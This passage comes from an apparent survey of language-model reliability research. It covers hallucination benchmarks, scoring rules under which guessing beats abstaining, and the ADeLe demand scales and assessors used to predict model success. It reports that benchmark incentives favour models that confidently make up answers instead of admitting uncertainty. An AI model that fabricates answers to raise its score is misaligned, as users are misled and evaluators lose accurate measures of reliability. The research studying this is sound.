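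Results on invented concepts are mixed as well. In *PhantomBench* (2026), larger Qwen 3 models were generally better at declining to explain things that don't exist, up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion version and the largest Llama 3 model were substantially worse, in some cases worse than the smallest models. Specialisation didn't reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical model, made things up 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. But BioMistral, another medical model, did so 76% of the time, compared with 67% for its general counterpart. Developers who want a cautious medical model need to train and test for caution directly.

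### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an explanation that fits both sets of results. It starts with pre-training, when a model can learn spelling from patterns but can't learn a stranger's birthday that way. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of made-up facts is roughly at least the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all its training data is true.

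Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most benchmarks give no credit for this. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average. Developers choose models and methods by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ultracrepidarianism fell from about 99% to 33%, the opposite of the trend in the *Nature* study, though more than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer one ahead. If each wrong answer lost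 a full point, they would score −51 and −4, and a model that never answered would beat both with 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining costs nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

$$t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. It can then guess in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would have serious consequences.

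They also tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the change. Developers can improve abstention, but doing so can lower their models' scores on the benchmarks they compete on.

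### Easy tasks and the pattern of errors since 2024

Newer models make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, but high average scores can hide the remaining mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that a model scoring 99.9% still fails 1,000 times per million queries. They generated variations of school maths problems and found that some capable smaller models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically on particular variations. Systematic failures are encouraging for prediction because a predictor can learn them. By concentrating on the failure-prone variations, the researchers could estimate failure rates with up to 156 times fewer model runs.

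Models have also become less sensitive to wording, but unevenly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across closely related prompts. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. Stronger models' scores dropped less on these instructions, but even GPT-5 failed three times as often under the stricter score.

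A model's rating of a problem's difficulty is still a poor guide to whether the model will solve it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated problems from a graduate economics exam. Their ratings identified the very hardest problems but were otherwise barely related to which ones they solved. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered their success rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems they otherwise solved at least half the time. The drop was largest on problems they had rated easy. *SciPredict* found a similar weakness when it compared models with human experts at predicting the results of scientific experiments. The two were about equally accurate overall, but the experts got about 80% right on questions they considered answerable without running the experiment and 5% on those they didn't. The models could not separate their reliable predictions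 from their unreliable ones in this way.

Some shaping still introduces errors directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to sound warmer and then tested them on facts, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% before the training, rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

Long responses are another source of errors. Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared models of up to 14 billion parameters with a stronger model at each point in a response. Larger models started with better knowledge but deteriorated faster as the response went on. After a fabrication, a model's measured uncertainty returned to normal within one token (a word or part of a word), but the raised risk of another error lasted up to 23 times longer. A monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty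 would miss much of that risk, which is an argument for the external assessors that Moros-Daval's group favours. However, these models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

An agent's many steps give it more opportunities to go wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, split models' errors into those that recur on every attempt and those that vary between attempts. In every task and leading model tested, the varying share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models had a larger varying share. So for long tasks, forecasters may again be able to predict only how often a model will fail.

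## Scales for what tasks demand and what models can do

The 2024 reliability study measured difficulty separately for each benchmark, for example by counting carries in additions and letters in anagrams. These measures don't apply to questions about law or medicine. Zhou and colleagues introduced a single set of scales for tasks posed in words in their April 2026 *Nature* paper. They scored 16,108 test instances on these scales and named the collection ADeLe, for Annotated Demand Levels. Moros-Daval's ECAI paper was a forerunner, but its features left out knowledge and lacked detailed rubrics.

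### Scoring what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales in three groups.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
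| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is high when a task is unlikely to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, so a model can't solve it from memory. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to do the task. Ten simple additions marked as one question have more volume than a single addition, but they need no more quantitative reasoning. A separate score from 0 to 100, called unguessability, accounts for multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by luck.

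The rubric for each scale describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each level. One of the paper's illustrations is the Sally–Anne test. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the test at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

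GPT-4o applied every rubric to every instance, which produced 289,944 scores. The instances came from 20 benchmarks that researchers had used in 2024. Five of the paper's authors, including Moros-Daval, then checked a sample of 50 instances per scale. Three of them scored each instance independently. They discussed instances where their scores differed by two or more levels and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

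They measured agreement with an index that is 1 for identical scores and 0 for scores that vary as much as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the people before they discussed their scores, and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. Researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good. The ECAI paper had no such check. But all five raters had helped write the paper that reports these scores, and they sometimes lacked the expertise to judge the hardest questions. Some scores also differed widely from GPT-4o's. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people gave level 0 for applied sciences and GPT-4o gave level 4.

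Agreement between people and GPT-4o shows that they apply the rubrics in similar ways, but not that the 18 scales measure different things. Most correlations between scales were low or moderate. Only two were above 0.8, those of conceptualisation with critical thinking and with logical reasoning.

### What the benchmarks measured

A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to test whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions averaged at least level 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They counted it as specific if its questions averaged below level 2 on the scale for every ability it wasn't supposed to measure.

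None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied enough only in how much attention and scanning it required. Three tests of reasoning about time varied enough only in how much everyday knowledge they required. MMLU-Pro covered a wide range of applied science, as its designers intended, but not of the other knowledge and reasoning they claimed to test. Six benchmarks didn't vary enough in any demand, and GPT-4o scored above 95% on four of them.

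This fits the 2022 workshop paper's finding that most tests of a capability also measure other skills, though the verdict depends on thresholds the authors chose. The specificity criterion is strict. OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems, fails it partly because solvers must work out which information is relevant, and it's hard to see how a difficult maths problem could avoid that. The sensitivity criterion also counts against any benchmark that deliberately keeps its questions at one level of difficulty.

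### From demands to abilities

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each demand level. At each level they keep only the instances on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure in a chemistry question is less likely to come from, say, its length. They then fit a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is how steeply success falls, and *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers report the area under the curve as the model's ability, which is usually almost the same as *a*. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails about half of level 4 questions, so it can't be trusted with them.

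Unlike an average score, an ability shouldn't change when someone adds harder questions to the test. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, and it answered 62% of the relevant instances correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each level 5 instance, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same and so would its ability. Abilities also don't depend on which other models the researchers test, whereas the difficulty scores in the ECAI paper did.

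Zhou and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the abilities completely independent of other tasks. They acknowledge in the supplement that keeping only the instances where one demand dominates makes the results depend on how demands occur together in the collection.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models knew more. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on almost every scale.

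### One model and four tests of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in conceptualisation. Its results on four benchmarks used to test reasoning look contradictory.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning, 0 for conceptualisation |
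| OlymMATH Easy (olympiad maths) | 61.8% | Mostly 3 for quantitative and logical reasoning, with some 4s |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | About 3 for reasoning, but higher for scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad maths) | 13.3% | More 4s for reasoning, with a few 5s |

GSM8K's demands are far below the model's abilities, so a high score there is weak evidence of harder reasoning. If the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower it a lot. OlymMATH Hard has more problems close to the limit of the model's abilities, where its success rate falls fastest. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it also requires specialised knowledge.

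The profiles explain the order of the scores better than the size of the last drop. With an ability above 4, the model should solve more than half of the problems at level 4, but it solved fewer than one in seven of the OlymMATH Hard problems, possibly because they require several abilities at once. If the model met each of three independent requirements 60% of the time, it would solve only 22% of the problems. The problems also require a lot of mathematical knowledge, and whole-number levels hide differences between problems at the same level.

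Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. Shojaee's team found that reasoning models failed once puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi became large enough, and took this as evidence that the models don't really reason. In the demand profiles, larger puzzles mainly scored higher on volume, while the demand for reasoning stayed in the middle of the scale. That is a good objection if following a procedure for hundreds of moves isn't a form of reasoning. Someone who thinks it is could reply that the rubrics simply define reasoning in a way that excludes it.

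### Predicting success on new questions

To predict success, the researchers trained a separate random forest, called an assessor, for each model. Its only inputs were a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. The assessors had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new instances of familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. They were also well calibrated, with predicted success rates differing from actual ones by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

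The strongest competitor was a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question. It matched predictions from the demand levels on familiar tasks, though with worse calibration, and was only slightly behind on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.79. Its performance fell much further on new benchmarks, where a common set of scales ought to help most.

Comparisons in the supplement show where the predictive power comes from. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models.

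| What the assessor was given | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The single rating comes from asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of scales is clearly better than this rating on new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where six inputs are nearly as good as 19. Explaining failures is therefore a stronger reason for having 18 scales than predicting them. Zhou and colleagues also argue for keeping them all because the most useful scales differed between families of models, and a scale that seems unimportant now may matter for later models.

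The fine-tuned LLaMA took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took about four seconds per model, not counting the scoring. GPT-4o has to apply the rubrics to each new question before the assessor can make a prediction, which adds to the computation needed to screen requests.

### Limits of the scales

The rubrics cover only text, and Zhou and colleagues tested them only in English. The collection has very few good questions above level 5, so the researchers had to extrapolate the abilities of the strongest models. The extrapolation depends partly on an assumption, built into the curves, that every model's success falls to zero by level 20. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Current models are much more capable, so the shortage of hard questions is a bigger problem now.

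Strong models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the annotator, the AUROC for o1 fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.67 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to combinations of demands missing from the training data. They expect better coverage to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but they haven't yet shown this.

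DeepSeek-V3's scores worked almost as well as GPT-4o's on average, which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one company's model. Scores from a much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, matched the human consensus less closely and gave worse predictions. GPT-4o was an annotator, a test subject and one of two graders in the study. Its predictability doesn't seem to come from having scored the questions, because it was also the most predictable model under DeepSeek-V3's scores. However, the researchers removed about 12% of the remaining instances because the graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly, and real requests include many such cases.

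The assessors predict whether answers will be correct, but a model may be able to do something without being inclined to do it. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for agents and for behavioural tendencies, or propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a method for measuring propensities that draws on ADeLe. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) tests whether adding propensities improves predictions. Researchers trained one assessor on the 18 demand levels of questions from six datasets, including American admission tests for college and law school, and another on the same levels plus estimated propensities. Some capabilities and propensities were predictive in one domain and irrelevant in another. The battery therefore uses a general set of propensities, so researchers can compare profiles across problems. However, the test used written questions,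 and an agent that can send emails or delete files has more ways to act on a bad tendency.

### Are the levels comparable across scales?

The levels are also meant to correspond to human success rates. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues assumed that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Using the same factor of ten on every scale would make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in chemistry. The Sally–Anne example casts doubt on this, because most children pass that test by about the age of five, whereas only one person in 1,000 should be able to pass a test at level 4.

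Romero and colleagues, including Moros-Daval, tested the assumption in their 2026 preprint. They collected questions with known human success rates from the PISA and TIMSS school tests, the ICAR reasoning tests, the UK Biobank health study and the 2024 reliability study. None of these sources represents the world population, so the researchers asked five language models to convert the rates into estimates for that population. In one PISA question, for example, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly worked out a man's walking speed. The models had to estimate what percentage of everyone alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

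For each scale, the researchers kept the questions on which that demand was highest and fitted a line to the average estimated difficulty at each level. The slope shows how many times rarer success becomes with each higher level.

| Scale | Times rarer per level | Times rarer over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Assumed for every scale* | *10* | *100* |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | about 300 |
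| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 10 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 9 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the same number means very different things on different scales. Romero and colleagues consider factors between 3 and 10 consistent with the original assumption and see no need to correct them. That seems lenient, since two levels of knowledge would make success 26 times rarer rather than 100 times. Some of the fits are also poor. The line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation in the averages, and the scale for modelling other minds had so few hard questions that its line sloped the wrong way.

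All the factors rest on language models' estimates of human success, which nobody can check against the world population. As an easier check, the researchers gave the models the success rate of one group, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked for the rate in the full sample that included it. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was at least 0.92. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.71. Using the group's own rate as the estimate gave a higher correlation on TIMSS, 0.83.

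The TIMSS errors also differed between groups of countries, with the correlation averaging about 0.59 for a cluster of mainly Western and English-speaking countries but only 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Extrapolating to the whole world is harder than either check, especially from ICAR, because most participants in its original sample were students and about three quarters lived in the United States. The estimates cast doubt on a universal factor of ten but are not accurate enough to replace it with exact values.

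Wrong factors wouldn't affect the prediction results. A random forest only uses whether a demand is above or below some level, so stretching a scale doesn't change the predictions as long as the levels stay in order. But wrong factors could affect the measured abilities, because the researchers choose the instances for each curve by checking that no other demand has a higher level. If level 3 for volume is harder than level 4 for comprehension, that comparison can pick the wrong instances.
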